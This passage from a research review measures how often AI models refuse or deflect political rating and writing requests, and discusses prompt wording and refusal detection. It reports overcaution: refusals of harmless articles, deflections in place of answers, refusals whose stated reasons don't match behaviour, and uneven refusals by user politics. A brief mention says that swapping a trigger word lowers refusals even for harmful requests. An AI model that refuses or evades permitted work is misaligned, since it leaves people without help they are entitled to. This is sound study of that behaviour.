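- *Unverified information.* GPT-5 declined the article "Tech bro", part of which is about the industry's support for Trump, because it couldn't check recent claims about real people.
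- *Legal risk.* GPT-5 declined the article "Weinstein effect", which lists people accused of sexual harassment or assault, because the allegations could be defamatory.

Length accounted for 69.8% of GPT-4.1's refusals but only 5.2% of GPT-5's. Without these refusals, GPT-4.1's rate falls from 3.9% to about 1.2% and GPT-5's from 1.2% to about 1.1%. Most of the apparent improvement may therefore come from fewer refusals to repeat long texts, with little change in how the model treats sensitive subjects. Length may also partly explain why GPT-4.1 refused most often on Biden, Trump and Kamala Harris, since Wikipedia's biographies of leading politicians tend to be long.

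This calculation takes the stated reasons at face value, which the researchers advise against. The article on the Uyghurs was longer than 97% of the others, but GPT-4.1 had repeated a longer article in more than 380 recorded cases. Some articles were still refused for length after the researchers had cut them to 19,000 characters. A model may have learned to write "too long" when something else about the text makes a refusal likely.

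Length does not prevent a model from giving a rating. The other three reasons for refusing could still apply, especially where the model has to quote an accusation in its rationale. The invented article "Who Runs the Country?" names nobody, so the risk of defamation is small, but models might refuse more often if an article accused a named official of leaking the president's plans.

### Unannounced changes on Israel and abortion

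Between August 18 and September 1, 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for articles on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. The researchers collected at most ten articles per topic, so the rise may amount to four articles. GPT-5 and the moderation endpoint showed no increase.

In the week of September 2, GPT-5's refusal rate for abortion rose from 0% to 20%. It had begun refusing two articles, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion", citing "potentially dangerous procedural details" in one reply and "detailed medical instructions or dosages" in another. About a week later, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for abortion reached 30%. OpenAI had announced no change in how its models handled the subject. On September 3, Texas legislators had passed a bill allowing private citizens to sue distributors of abortion medication, but the timing is the only evidence that the bill and the refusals are connected.

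Models vary from one attempt to the next, so a few new refusals could be chance. To check, Dai and colleagues sent GPT-4.1 some of the articles another 100 times each:

| Article | Explicit refusals in 100 attempts |
|---|---|
| "History of abortion" | 100 |
| "Abortion" | 88 |
| "Anti-abortion movements" | 75 |
| "Skilled worker" (for comparison) | 0 |

GPT-4.1 had never refused "Anti-abortion movements" in the regular rounds. If its chance of refusal had been 75% all along, it would have repeated the article three times in a row less than 2% of the time. A real change is therefore more likely than chance, though the researchers had no set of 100 attempts from before September for comparison. The evidence for a change on Israel is weaker because they describe no similar set of repeated attempts for it.

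AI Watchman made only one attempt per article, so small changes in its figures mean little. The researchers had to limit their spending because one round cost about $55 for GPT-4.1 and $150 to $210 for GPT-5. A newspaper that rates a few hundred articles could afford to run the same test set each month, and would notice if a model stopped answering.

### Protest flyers, limericks and yes-or-no questions

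In March 2026 the Oversight Board gave ten models seven requests about leaders and governments in ten places. Five of the places enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey). The Board classed the other five as permissive (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). Two of the requests were for critical material (a protest flyer and a satirical limerick). On average, the models refused 14% of these for the permissive places and 34% for the restrictive ones.

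The averages conceal very different models. The Board's text gives rates for eight of the ten:

| Model | Permissive places | Restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |

A separate breakdown for Taiwan contradicts some of these figures for the Google, DeepSeek and OpenAI models. The numbers would agree if the Board had labeled several rows with the wrong model.

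These are refusals to write, and the Board also counted a flyer as a refusal if it was neutral about its target, and a limerick if it mentioned nothing bad about its target. The models often gave reasons for refusing that didn't match their behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping, sometimes with the explanation that it doesn't make such material about any political leader, but it wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles.

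Three further requests asked for a yes-or-no opinion on whether a leader had done a good job, whether there were good reasons to join a protest, and whether the user should support the government. The models refused these requests 41% of the time for both groups of places, and their ranking by refusal rate changed. Gemini 3 Flash, which had written every flyer and limerick, was one of the two models that refused most often. Llama 4 Maverick and both DeepSeek models, which had refused about a third of the critical material for restrictive places, almost never refused to answer yes or no.

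The opinion questions called for a yes or no, which has the same form as a rating, but they asked for the model's own view of a government. Their refusal rates are therefore no better than those for the flyers at predicting how often a model will refuse to rate content.

### Essays and posts for a Swedish election

Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, found far fewer refusals in a study of political writing in Swedish. They combined 107 policy proposals, such as adopting the euro, with 77 kinds of text, including essays, speeches and press releases. Each combination had three versions: one neutral, one calling the proposal a good idea and one calling it a bad idea. They sent all 24,717 prompts to each of six models between July 30 and August 12, 2026.

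Of the 146,350 usable replies, 1,301 (0.9%) were refusals. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the highest rate at 2.9%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.9%), Grok 4.3 (0.7%), Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.6%), OpenAI's GPT Chat Latest (0.2%) and Mistral Large (0.1%). Gemini 2.5 Flash classified the replies, and the researchers had not finished checking its labels against human ones.

DeepSeek's refusal rate depends heavily on whether blank responses count as refusals. The researchers excluded 1,952 blank responses, of which 1,720 came from DeepSeek. Counting all of DeepSeek's blanks as refusals would bring its rate to nearly 10%. They probably weren't refusals, because all but one carried a code showing that the model had reached its length limit, presumably while still reasoning and before it wrote anything visible. A user would still have received nothing for 7% of requests.

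GPT refused less often than Grok but also took sides less often. With the neutral version of the prompts, GPT's texts were mostly balanced or ambivalent on 77 of the 107 proposals, and Grok's were on nine. In a rating task, the equivalent would be giving a neutral rating by default.

### Counting evasion as well as refusal

*There Is No War in Ba Sing Se*, the earlier audit by Lipphardt and colleagues, tried to count evasive answers as well as refusals. The researchers sent 1,118 sensitive questions and statements to 15 models in 13 languages, accessing the online models through 12 countries. The prompt told the model only to respond to the statement. Across more than 700,000 responses, they separated outright refusals ("hard" moderation) from evasions, heavy disclaimers, partial answers and false information ("soft" moderation).

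The two kinds of refusal together made up 20.6% of GPT-4.1's responses and 38.4% of Claude 3.5 Haiku's, the lowest and highest figures among the models. The combined rate was 17.1% for politics and 52.8% for hate speech. Outright refusals alone were much rarer, at 8.5% for hate speech.

The broad category includes replies that few people would call a failure to answer. When the researchers submitted the statement "Gay people are a burden to our society", Gemini 2.0 Flash strongly disagreed and explained why. They counted this as soft moderation because the model hadn't gone along with the user. Their own classifier labeled 53.9% of all responses as soft moderation, while Gemini and ChatGPT, acting as judges, labeled about 16%. Because these estimates differ so much, the order of the models is more informative than the rates.

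The combined rate, averaged over the models, also varied by language, from 22.4% for Portuguese to 33.8% for Zulu. Differences between countries are harder to interpret. Russia had the highest rate, 33.0%, but the OpenAI and Gemini models weren't available there, so its average excluded GPT-4.1, which had the lowest rate, but included Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had the highest. Comparing a single model across countries avoids this problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash moderated about 29% of responses to statements about German politics when the request came from Brazil, about 35% when it came from Germany and more than 50% when it came from India.

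All of these models date from early 2025 or before.

### Developers' tests and newer models

Developers also publish refusal rates. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts, mostly about American politics. Each pair approached one subject from opposite political sides. The tasks ranged from writing persuasive essays and jokes to evaluating the evidence for a position, which is closer to rating, but Anthropic published only one combined rate per model. Llama 4 Maverick refused 9% of the time, Claude Opus 4.1 5%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 3%, and Grok 4 almost never. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the replies, including its own. When GPT-5 graded a sample, the refusal scores were similar (a correlation of 0.82).

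The Oversight Board's study tested the same versions of Llama and the two Claude models, but Llama had the lowest refusal rate of the three instead of the highest. For permissive places, Llama refused no requests for flyers or limericks, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 16% and Claude Opus 4.1 refused more than half. So whether Claude or Llama refuses more political requests depends on the requests. The models' instructions also differed between the studies, since Anthropic tested each of these models with the standing instructions from its developer's own chatbot, while the Board told every model to follow the user's instructions exactly.

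More recent measurements show equally wide gaps. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) tested models on political prompts that included a biography of the user. On the first attempt, Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 17.9% of these prompts, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 5.4% and GPT-6 Luna 2.4%. The much older Llama 3.1 8B refused 29.7%, and its rate varied more with the user's race than with their ideology. The refusals partly reflect chance, and the researchers sent the refused prompts again.

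Refusal rates can differ more between two models from one developer than between models from rival companies. In *Poli-Bias* (2026), which used prompts about international conflicts, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B refused 21.1% of the time, while the smaller GPT-OSS-20B refused 0.7%, the same rate as Google's Gemma 4 31B. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B fully refused 22.2% of prompts and the larger Qwen3.5-397B refused 10.6%, so size alone doesn't predict which model will refuse more.

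Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.1, one of the company's newest models, "rarely over-refused benign requests" on sensitive topics. This is the developer's own result, and it covers a wide range of subjects without separating out politics. Mythos 5.1 is the version for approved users. The public version, Claude Fable 5.1, has the same underlying model but stricter filters for biology and cybersecurity, and Anthropic expects the cybersecurity filters to block some harmless requests. An operator who uses Fable to rate articles about hacking could therefore see refusals that the test of Mythos would not show.

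### Why the causes are hard to separate

Training, filters, law and company policy could each produce differences like these, and they influence one another. For example, Chinese law requires AI companies' output to reflect "core socialist values". A company could comply by selecting its training data, rewarding certain answers during training, or adding a filter afterwards, and the user might see the same refusal in each case.

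In the Oversight Board's results, refusals were more common for places where criticism is illegal, but the law may not be the cause. These places also differ from permissive ones in other ways, including how dangerous it is to protest there and what people have written about their leaders online. Gemini 3 Pro did cite Thailand's laws against insulting the king, although the request came from Australia. But Taiwan has strong protections for speech, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 still refused 47.5% of requests for critical material about it, compared with 7.5% for the other permissive places. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused no requests about China or Saudi Arabia, so any effect the laws have must depend on how a company builds its model.

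The Board turned off the optional filters in the Google and Microsoft services it used to access the models. Large differences in refusal rates remained, so those filters could not explain them. The Board could not see what each company had built into the model itself.

Company policy shifts under political pressure, but a change in refusals may have other causes. OpenAI said in February 2025 that it would give more weight to "intellectual freedom", and that July the Trump administration announced that the federal government would only buy models that were "ideologically neutral". Fortune (2025) connected Anthropic's test of political bias with the administration's campaign against "woke AI". Yet when GPT-4.1 began refusing articles about Israel, GPT-5 did not. A company-wide policy should have affected both models, so a trial on one model or a side effect of some other update is at least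 as plausible.

Anthropic has published some of the traits it trains Claude to have. One, in use since early 2024, is that Claude doesn't write rhetoric that could "unduly alter people's political views". This trait could make Claude decline to write a protest flyer but still rate an article about the protest. It can't by itself explain why Claude wrote flyers against Trump but refused to write them against Xi.

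To isolate the effect of training, researchers would need copies of one model from before and after a particular training stage, which companies rarely release. Outsiders can more easily isolate what a company's service adds by running a downloadable model themselves and comparing it with the company's API. Lipphardt and colleagues did this with DeepSeek V3. According to their abstract, the local copy was more evasive, but their detailed results show more soft moderation through the API (26.8% of responses) than locally (23.2%). The detailed figures are probably right, because the API also moderated statements about religion in China more often (41.4% against about 24%). Outright refusals hardly differed, at 3.5% through the API and 4% locally. A simple filter would probably add refusals or errors rather than evasive prose, so the API may have differed in some other way, such as hidden instructions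 to the model.

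## How the wording of the request changes the result

Users have some control over whether they get a rating, because they can send the same article to the same model with very different instructions. Here are two invented requests for a rating of "Who Runs the Country?". The first is vague:

> I'm a conservative and I keep seeing articles like this. Is it biased deep-state nonsense? Give it a score and tell me what you think.

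The second is precise:

> Our editors are sorting an archive of opinion articles. Rate how much this one relies on a claim that a group is secretly working together to control events. Judge what the article alleges, whether or not it is true. Answer "absent", "minor" or "central". If part of the article is missing, answer "cannot determine". Give only the label.

The vague request leaves the scale and the word "biased" undefined, asks for the model's opinion, and reveals the user's politics. If the model gave a rating only for the precise request, the result wouldn't show which of these differences mattered. There seems to be no published test of such a pair, but several experiments change one part of a prompt at a time.

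### Labels, scores and failures of format

The fullest of these experiments is now mainly of historical interest. Atreja, Ashkinaze and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Design Matters for Computational Social Science Tasks but in Unpredictable Ways*, tested three models from 2023: ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo), Google's PaLM 2 and Falcon-7B, a small open model. Each model had four rating tasks:

- *Toxicity:* say whether each of 3,480 social media comments was toxic.
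- *Sentiment:* give each of 2,210 film reviews one of five labels, from "very negative" to "very positive".
- *Rumour stance:* say whether one tweet supported, denied, questioned or merely commented on another (1,675 pairs).
- *News frames:* sort 1,301 headlines about gun violence into nine frames, such as "gun rights" and "mental health".

The researchers varied the prompt in four ways. They asked for a label or numerical probabilities, asked for an explanation or not, defined the labels or not, and used standard or shortened wording. Combining these gave 16 prompts for each task except sentiment, which had eight because its labels were not defined. The models produced 362,928 replies in all.

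A reply counted as "compliant" if a program could find exactly one permitted label in it or, for probabilities, at least one valid label and scores that added up to 1. On the toxicity task, PaLM 2 and ChatGPT complied more than 99% of the time with every prompt variation, and Falcon complied 87% or 88% of the time. The table shows compliance on the other tasks before and after each change to the prompt.

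| Task and model | Label → score | No explanation → explanation | No definitions → definitions | Standard → shortened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, Falcon | 83% → 41% | 59% → 65% | – | 64% → 61% |
| Sentiment, PaLM 2 | 77% → 93% | 78% → 92% | – | 96% → 74% |
| Sentiment, ChatGPT | 100% → 98% | 100% → 98% | – | 100% → 98% |
| Stance, Falcon | 72% → 17% | 34% → 55% | 46% → 43% | 42% → 46% |
| Stance, PaLM 2 | 97% → 74% | 85% → 86% | 91% → 81% | 74% → 97% |
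| Stance, ChatGPT | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| Frames, Falcon | 83% → 19% | 39% → 64% | 65% → 38% | 51% → 52% |
| Frames, PaLM 2 | 19% → 22% | 20% → 21% | 40% → 1% | 26% → 15% |
| Frames, ChatGPT | 100% → 88% | 93% → 96% | 90% → 99% | 94% → 95% |

Asking for scores sharply reduced Falcon's compliance on all three of these tasks, but the examples in the paper look like failures to do the task rather than refusals. Falcon gave one film review five probabilities that added up to 2.8, and answered one question about a pair of tweets with "Mike Pence is a hypocrite." PaLM 2 often failed to comply on the sentiment task because it wrote "negative" when it had to choose between "very negative" and "somewhat negative". Asking for a score for each label raised its compliance because it made this mistake less often.

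Atreja and colleagues report frequent refusals only when PaLM 2 was asked to label news frames. Their example is a stock message that begins "I'm not able to help with that, as I'm only a language model." They don't count refusals separately from other failures, so their table shows only that refusals made up at most 60% of replies without definitions and at most 99% with them. If most of those failures were refusals, then adding definitions, which is usually good advice, made PaLM 2 refuse nearly everything. The definitions may have triggered a filter by adding more words about guns, race or mental illness. PaLM 2 labelled almost all the toxic comments, so hostile language alone can't have caused the refusals.

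### Room for an explanation

Asking for an explanation raised compliance in some cases and barely changed it in others. It also changed the ratings. ChatGPT labelled 20% of the film reviews "neutral" when asked for only a label or score, and 54% when also asked to explain its answer. Human raters had labelled 18% of them neutral. ChatGPT's accuracy fell from 46% to 36% when it had to explain. An operator who added "and explain why" would therefore have got default neutral ratings in place of many definite ones, with no refusals to alert them to the problem.

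ChatGPT probably wrote these explanations too late for them to affect its labels. The standard prompts for toxicity and stance asked for the answer on the first line and the explanation on the second. If the sentiment prompts used the same order, ChatGPT had usually output "neutral" before it wrote any reasons, so the request for an explanation was enough to change the label.

Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) provide a better test of refusals in *No for Some, Yes for Others*. They asked 16 open models to judge whether some texts were offensive, whether others were polite, and whether one sentence followed from another. Most of the prompts asked how a particular kind of person, such as "a Muslim person", would label the text. Some prompts left the form of the answer open, and others added "Only answer with the label", with or without an instruction to pick one of the options.

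On average, the models refused 14.7% of the requests about offensiveness, 5.6% of those about politeness and 1.4% of those about logic. The paper gives several models' refusal rates on offensiveness for the open prompts. About a third of the prompts were open, so the rates for the rest can be worked out from the overall averages:

| Model | Open prompts | Label-only prompts (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
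| Llama 3 8B | 55% | about 8% |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 52% | under 1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 40% | under 1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 61% | about 84% |
| Llama 2 13B | 74% | about 94% |

Telling the first three models to answer only with the label seems to have removed most of their refusals. The two Llama 2 models refused more often when given that instruction, so the paper's general conclusion that open prompts draw more refusals doesn't hold for them.

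Some of the refusals to open prompts may not have been refusals. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues used a program that detected refusals by their opening words, including "no" followed by a comma or full stop, and nobody checked its decisions by hand. Asked "Would a Muslim person classify the following text as offensive or not offensive?", a model could reasonably begin "No, a Muslim person would probably not mind this", which the program would count as a refusal. The results are consistent with this. One open prompt was worded as a statement ("A Muslim person would label this text as..."), and across all tasks and models its odds of a refusal were only about a fifth of those for the open prompt that began "Given a text, would a...".

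Most of the newer models in this study hardly ever refused. Llama 3.2 3B refused 0.1% of the requests about offensiveness and Qwen 2.5 32B refused none, whatever the wording. The Gemma 2 models were an exception and refused more than their predecessors. The choice of model affected refusals more than the task, the person described or the wording did.

### One request or two

A model or a filter may allow a bare label such as "central" but block the rationale, which may have to quote a slur or repeat an accusation against a named official.

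Suppose a platform submits 1,000 posts, and the model refuses to rate 20 of them and will rate but not explain another 80. If the platform asks for a rating and an explanation in one request, it will get between 900 and 980 ratings, depending on how often the model gives a rating before declining to explain it. If it asks for the rating first and the explanation in a second request, it will get 980 ratings and 900 explanations. These figures are invented, and no published experiment seems to have compared how often models refuse under the two methods. Atreja and colleagues always asked for the label and explanation together.

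Splitting the request means the platform pays to process each post twice. The second request also has to tell the model which label it gave, and the model may then defend that label whether or not it is right. An operator could test for this by occasionally supplying the wrong label and seeing whether the model objects.

Asking for the rating and the explanation in a single request may help if the explanation comes first, because the model can then use it to reach the rating, though the improvement may be small. *FaithLens* (2025) compared how well models detect claims that a source document doesn't support, and found that requiring an explanation before the answer had little or no effect on the general-purpose models' scores.

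A missing rationale is a greater loss to the operator if rationales describe how the model reached its rating. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) tested this by comparing the parts of a question that most affected a model's answer with the parts its explanation mentioned. The two could differ, so a plausible explanation could be misleading. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) counts an explanation as faithful if it helps an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions, and argues that models' explanations do help. The two findings are compatible, since an incomplete explanation can still be informative. An operator without a rationale can also learn something about what affected a rating by editing the text and requesting a new one, for example by checking whether removing the sentence about officials who "quietly agreed" changes the label from "central" to "absent".

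### Definitions and the names of labels

The precise request defines what the model should look for. In *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026) tested whether current models use such definitions. They gave Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B and Claude Sonnet 5 the same texts with competing published definitions of six concepts, including protest, terrorism, hate speech and fake news. As a control, they reworded some definitions without changing their meaning.

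Changing the definition always changed more labels than rewording it. For protest, switching definitions changed the labels on 40% to 47% of the texts, depending on the model, while rewording one definition changed 6% to 12%. One text described about a dozen people protesting outside a high school. All three models counted it as a protest when the definition required three participants and rejected it when the definition required 50, citing that minimum.

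For hate speech, changing the definition made a difference of only 3% to 5%, compared with 1% to 2% for rewording. The models labelled at most 3.3% of these randomly chosen texts as hateful under any definition, so the labels could differ on only a few texts. The small difference therefore doesn't show that the models ignored the definitions.

Some of the label changes after a rewording would have happened with the original wording too. When Mamaev and colleagues resent some prompts to Sonnet unchanged, it changed 5% of its labels on protest and 12% on assassination. Rewording the definition of assassination also changed 12% of the labels, so random variation between runs could explain that entire effect.

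Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, ran a harsher test by swapping the definitions of the labels in three collections of political texts. A prompt might define "news", for example, as "a text that argues for a view". The models rarely followed the swapped definitions, and standard fine-tuning (further training on labelled examples) didn't reliably help. The two studies suggest that a definition can widen or narrow a familiar label's usual meaning but rarely overrides it.

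When asked about the deep-state article, the model may still apply the everyday meaning of "conspiracy theory" and hesitate to pass judgement, even if an operator defines the term to include true allegations. The precise request avoids the term. It also gives the editors a narrower answer, since they can't tell from a label of "central" whether the article is credible.

### An allowed "cannot determine"

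Every prompt in Mamaev and colleagues' study let the model answer "INDETERMINATE" when the text lacked something the definition required. How often the models did so depended heavily on the definition. Gemma gave this answer for 17% of the texts under one definition of terrorism and 71% under another. For fake news, Gemma gave it at least 77% of the time, because the texts were single-sentence claims and some definitions depended on the outlet that published them. A high share of "cannot determine" answers may therefore mean that the text lacks the facts needed to answer the question.

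The way the operator batches the texts can also change the result. Sonnet received up to 50 at a time, and on fake news it tended to give a whole batch the same label. When the researchers resubmitted one batch with the same prompt, all 50 labels switched from "INDETERMINATE" to "EXCLUDE", the label for texts that don't fit the definition. Sending articles one at a time would cost more but would prevent one doubtful article from affecting the others.

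Every prompt in the study offered a "cannot determine" label, and the study doesn't report refusals, so it can't show whether a model without that label would guess or refuse. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b probably guessed in some cases and refused in others when it rated well-known news outlets. A controlled test would send the same texts with and without the label and count the refusals in each case.

### Purpose and loaded words

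Explaining why the user wants a rating seems sensible, but no controlled test appears to have checked whether it reduces refusals. It doesn't reliably prevent them. GPT-5 refused to label 22% of hateful posts even though the prompt called it a safety classifier, and Meta's small models refused interviews about gun violence even though the prompts described the research. GPT-5 refused less often when researchers recast the task as a trial, but that changed much more than the stated purpose.

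The closest evidence concerns requests for help with scientific misconduct. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests and What to Do* (2026) changed one feature at a time in 116 such requests and sent them to eight models. Adding the user's personal motive raised refusals from 55% to 63%, and spelling out the facts that the user wanted to hide raised them from 49% to 65%. These details made a bad request look worse. Context that shows an innocent purpose, such as a newspaper sorting its archive, could easily lower refusals instead.

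The largest change in that study was a rise in refusals from 52% to 88% when the researchers asked the model whether an action was acceptable instead of asking it to carry the action out. If they counted replies such as "No, that would be misconduct" as refusals, part of the increase came from models giving the requested judgement. The result would then be weaker evidence against the idea that models judge more readily than they write.

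A single word can also make a model refuse a harmless request. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) studied this in small open models and found that replacing the word most associated with refusal made them refuse less often, even when the request was harmful. An operator can safely remove such words from the instructions, as the precise request does with "deep state", but removing them from the article would change what the model is rating.

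Loaded political terms may be more likely to change a model's answer than to make it refuse. *Framing the Narrative* asked ten models political questions in pairs that differed only in loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Every model gave a usable answer on a five-point scale at least 97% of the time. But GPT-6 Luna took opposite sides in 20.9% of the pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in fewer than 1%. These questions asked for the models' views on policy, and wording might affect a model less when it rates articles. Still, an instruction to score "deep-state nonsense" strongly hints at the answer the user expects.

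### Whose judgement, and who is asking

A prompt can ask how a certain kind of person would rate a text, or it can describe the user who wants the rating, and the two are easy to confuse.

Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues compared prompts that named a kind of person with prompts that simply asked for a label. When the task was to judge offensiveness, Qwen 1.5 32B refused 17.3% of the prompts that named a kind of person and none of the others. Llama 3 8B refused 23.5% of the prompts that named a kind of person and about 9% of the others. Averaged over models and tasks, prompts about a Black person drew the most refusals (14.7%) and those about an able-bodied person the fewest (4.2%). The researchers treat all of these as false refusals, but a model might be refusing to guess what Black people in general find offensive rather than refusing to rate the text. An operator who doesn't need a particular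 group's view can avoid the problem by leaving the group out of the prompt.

The user-biography experiment in *Framing the Narrative* asked the model to answer political questions and gave it no text to rate, so its refusal rates don't apply to rating requests. Each prompt opened with a few words about the user's race, gender, age, education and political ideology, followed by a question from a national election survey and a five-point scale. One question was whether the United States should give military assistance to Israel.

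These are the shares of prompts that three of the models refused on the first attempt:

| Model | Liberal user | Neutral user | Conservative user | All users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.2% | 33.3% | 34.6% | 29.7% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.2% | 11.9% | 25.5% | 17.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 3.1% | 7.0% | 13.5% | 7.8% |

All three models refused conservative users more often than liberal users who asked the same questions. GPT-6 Luna refused only 2.4% of prompts overall, and its refusal rate varied little with the user's biography. The subject of the prompt often affected refusals more than the user's biography did. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 72% of the prompts about abortion but 4.5% of those about Gaza, while Llama 3.1 8B refused 59% of those about Gaza. Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate also varied with the user's race. It refused Indigenous users 43% of the time and every other group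 between 25% and 31%.

The experiment shows that changing one word of the biography can change the refusal rate, but not that having a biography causes refusals, because the researchers give no first-attempt refusal rates for prompts without one. Llama 3.1 8B failed to give a usable answer to 30% of the survey questions without a biography, and to 17% with one after up to five retries. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the figures were 8% without a biography and 12% with one. The retries make these comparisons uneven, but the results don't suggest a large general effect.

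Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite refused 5.4% of the biography prompts on the first attempt, but 41% had no usable answer even after the retries. In most of those cases, it deflected by giving an overview of the issue without a number. Allowing longer answers didn't help. Gemini also left conservative users without a usable answer more often than liberal ones (47% against 37%), a difference that would not show up in a count of explicit refusals.

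When the models did answer, their answers leaned towards the user's own politics. On the five-point scale, GPT-6 Luna's average answers to liberal and conservative users were 0.68 points apart, and Claude Haiku 5.5's were 0.61 apart. If rating requests work similarly, the words "I'm a conservative" at the start of the vague request could affect both whether the model scores the article and what score it gives.

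## Counting refusals and handling the missing ratings

An operator who counts only explicit refusals can miss most of the questions that a model doesn't answer. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, for example, deflected far more survey questions than it openly refused.

When a prompt permits only a few labels, such as "absent", "minor", "central" and "cannot determine", a program can easily find the usable ratings by accepting only replies that consist of a single label. Sorting the remaining replies into refusals, abstentions, deflections and formatting mistakes is harder. Refusals are hardest to find in rationales, which have no fixed wording, so the operator has to search all of them.

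### Ways to detect a refusal

*API signals* take no extra work to collect, but they miss refusals that the model writes as ordinary prose. When Anthropic's classifiers refuse a request, the API also returns a category and an explanation, so an operator can count these refusals by cause. The company warns that a conversation will keep producing refusals until the developer removes or rephrases the turn that caused the first one. If a program rates fifty articles in one conversation, a single article could cause a long run of refusals.

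*Phrase matching* searches replies for wording such as "I cannot". *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), a study of biosecurity risks, tested a list of 31 phrases on 200 replies that two people had labelled. Of the replies the list flagged, 93% were refusals, but it missed 41 of the 94 refusals, mostly because the models had declined indirectly. Using the list alone would have given a refusal rate of 28.5% instead of 47%.

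Phrase lists do worse on everyday requests. Glass and Miron tried a widely used list of 13 phrases on their 4.2 million examples. Of the replies it flagged, their main model had marked 81% as compliant on all five passes, since "I cannot" also appears in normal answers. The list found only 4% of the replies that human annotators considered non-compliant, partly because Glass and Miron also count replies such as "the passage doesn't say" as non-compliant, which the list's designers weren't looking for.

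A phrase list tailored to the task can work well. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) asked Gemma 3 12B to complete sentences from Wikipedia, and built its list after examining a sample of 250 prompts. In a manual check of 504 replies, the list flagged no valid completions and missed only about 1.5% of the failures. But it included phrases such as "please provide", which Gemma used to ask for the rest of the prompt. Only 38 of the 1,743 failures were explicit refusals, and the rest were closer to deflections. Gemma's refusal rate on this task was therefore 13.2% if deflections count and 0.3% if they don't.

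Checking *response length* adds little to phrase matching as a way to detect refusals. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, treated any explanation shorter than 50 characters as a refusal, but this rule caught no refusals that their phrase list had missed. The rule would be useless for ratings, because a valid rating may be a single digit.

A second model used to judge replies usually agrees with people about 90% to 95% of the time. In Li and colleagues' study, GPT-5.5 matched the human labels on 95 of 100 replies. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, a model trained to detect refusals matched the human labels on 90% of replies, about as often as the two human labelers agreed with each other. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) combined a phrase filter with a model and reached about 92%. The researchers noticed that the model classified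 replies better when they also asked for its reasons.

Model judges often mistake a hesitant answer for a refusal. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), a panel of models matched the majority label of three human annotators on 45 of 50 replies. In each of the other five cases, the panel labeled the reply a refusal, while the annotators voted two to one that it was not.

Mistaking an answer for a refusal can be a serious error when the answer is a number. In *The Alignment Veto*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025) gave 26 models survey questions about values in the Middle East and North Africa, to be answered on a scale. The questions were about people's opinions rather than a supplied text. The researchers used a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to detect refusals. Three people checked 500 of the replies it had labelled as refusals and found that 136 (27%) contained an answer. In some of these, the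 model said it had no data and then estimated "3".

Correcting these labels changed some results a great deal. FANAR-1.9B, a model specialised in Arabic, had appeared to refuse sensitive questions 20.5 percentage points more often than harmless ones, but the gap shrank to 1.9 points after correction. Across all 26 models, the average gap fell only from 7.3 to 6.2 points. An operator can avoid much of this problem by searching apparent refusals for a rating before counting them, as long as the search excludes numbers that only repeat the scale.

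A judge model can also label the same reply differently from one pass to the next. In each of Glass and Miron's five passes, the model marked about 3% of the examples as non-compliant, but it gave only 1.28% that label in all five. Repeating the classification identifies doubtful replies for a person to check, but it doesn't correct errors that the model makes every time.

*Human coding* is the standard for testing the other methods. Researchers usually report agreement between coders as Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

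kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If two people agree on 90% of replies and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is (0.9 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5), or 0.8. The coders in Li and colleagues' study reached 1.0 on whether a reply complied, and Glass and Miron's reached 0.93. So the coders within each study applied their definition consistently, but another team with a different definition could count different replies.

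### When refusals are rare

Even a good detector can make a low refusal rate look higher than it is. Suppose a model refuses 100 of 10,000 rating requests, and the detector catches 95 of these refusals but also wrongly flags 2% of the 9,900 answers. It will flag 293 replies in all, so the measured refusal rate will be 2.9% when the true rate is 1%.

WildGuard, a safety model that can detect refusals, found 94% of the non-compliant replies in Glass and Miron's human-labelled sample, more than any other published method they tested. Across the whole collection, however, it flagged seven times as many replies as their own model had marked on all five passes.

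People can correct for such errors by checking a random sample of the flagged replies and another of the unflagged ones, which gives the detector's precision and recall:

estimated refusals = flagged replies × precision ÷ recall

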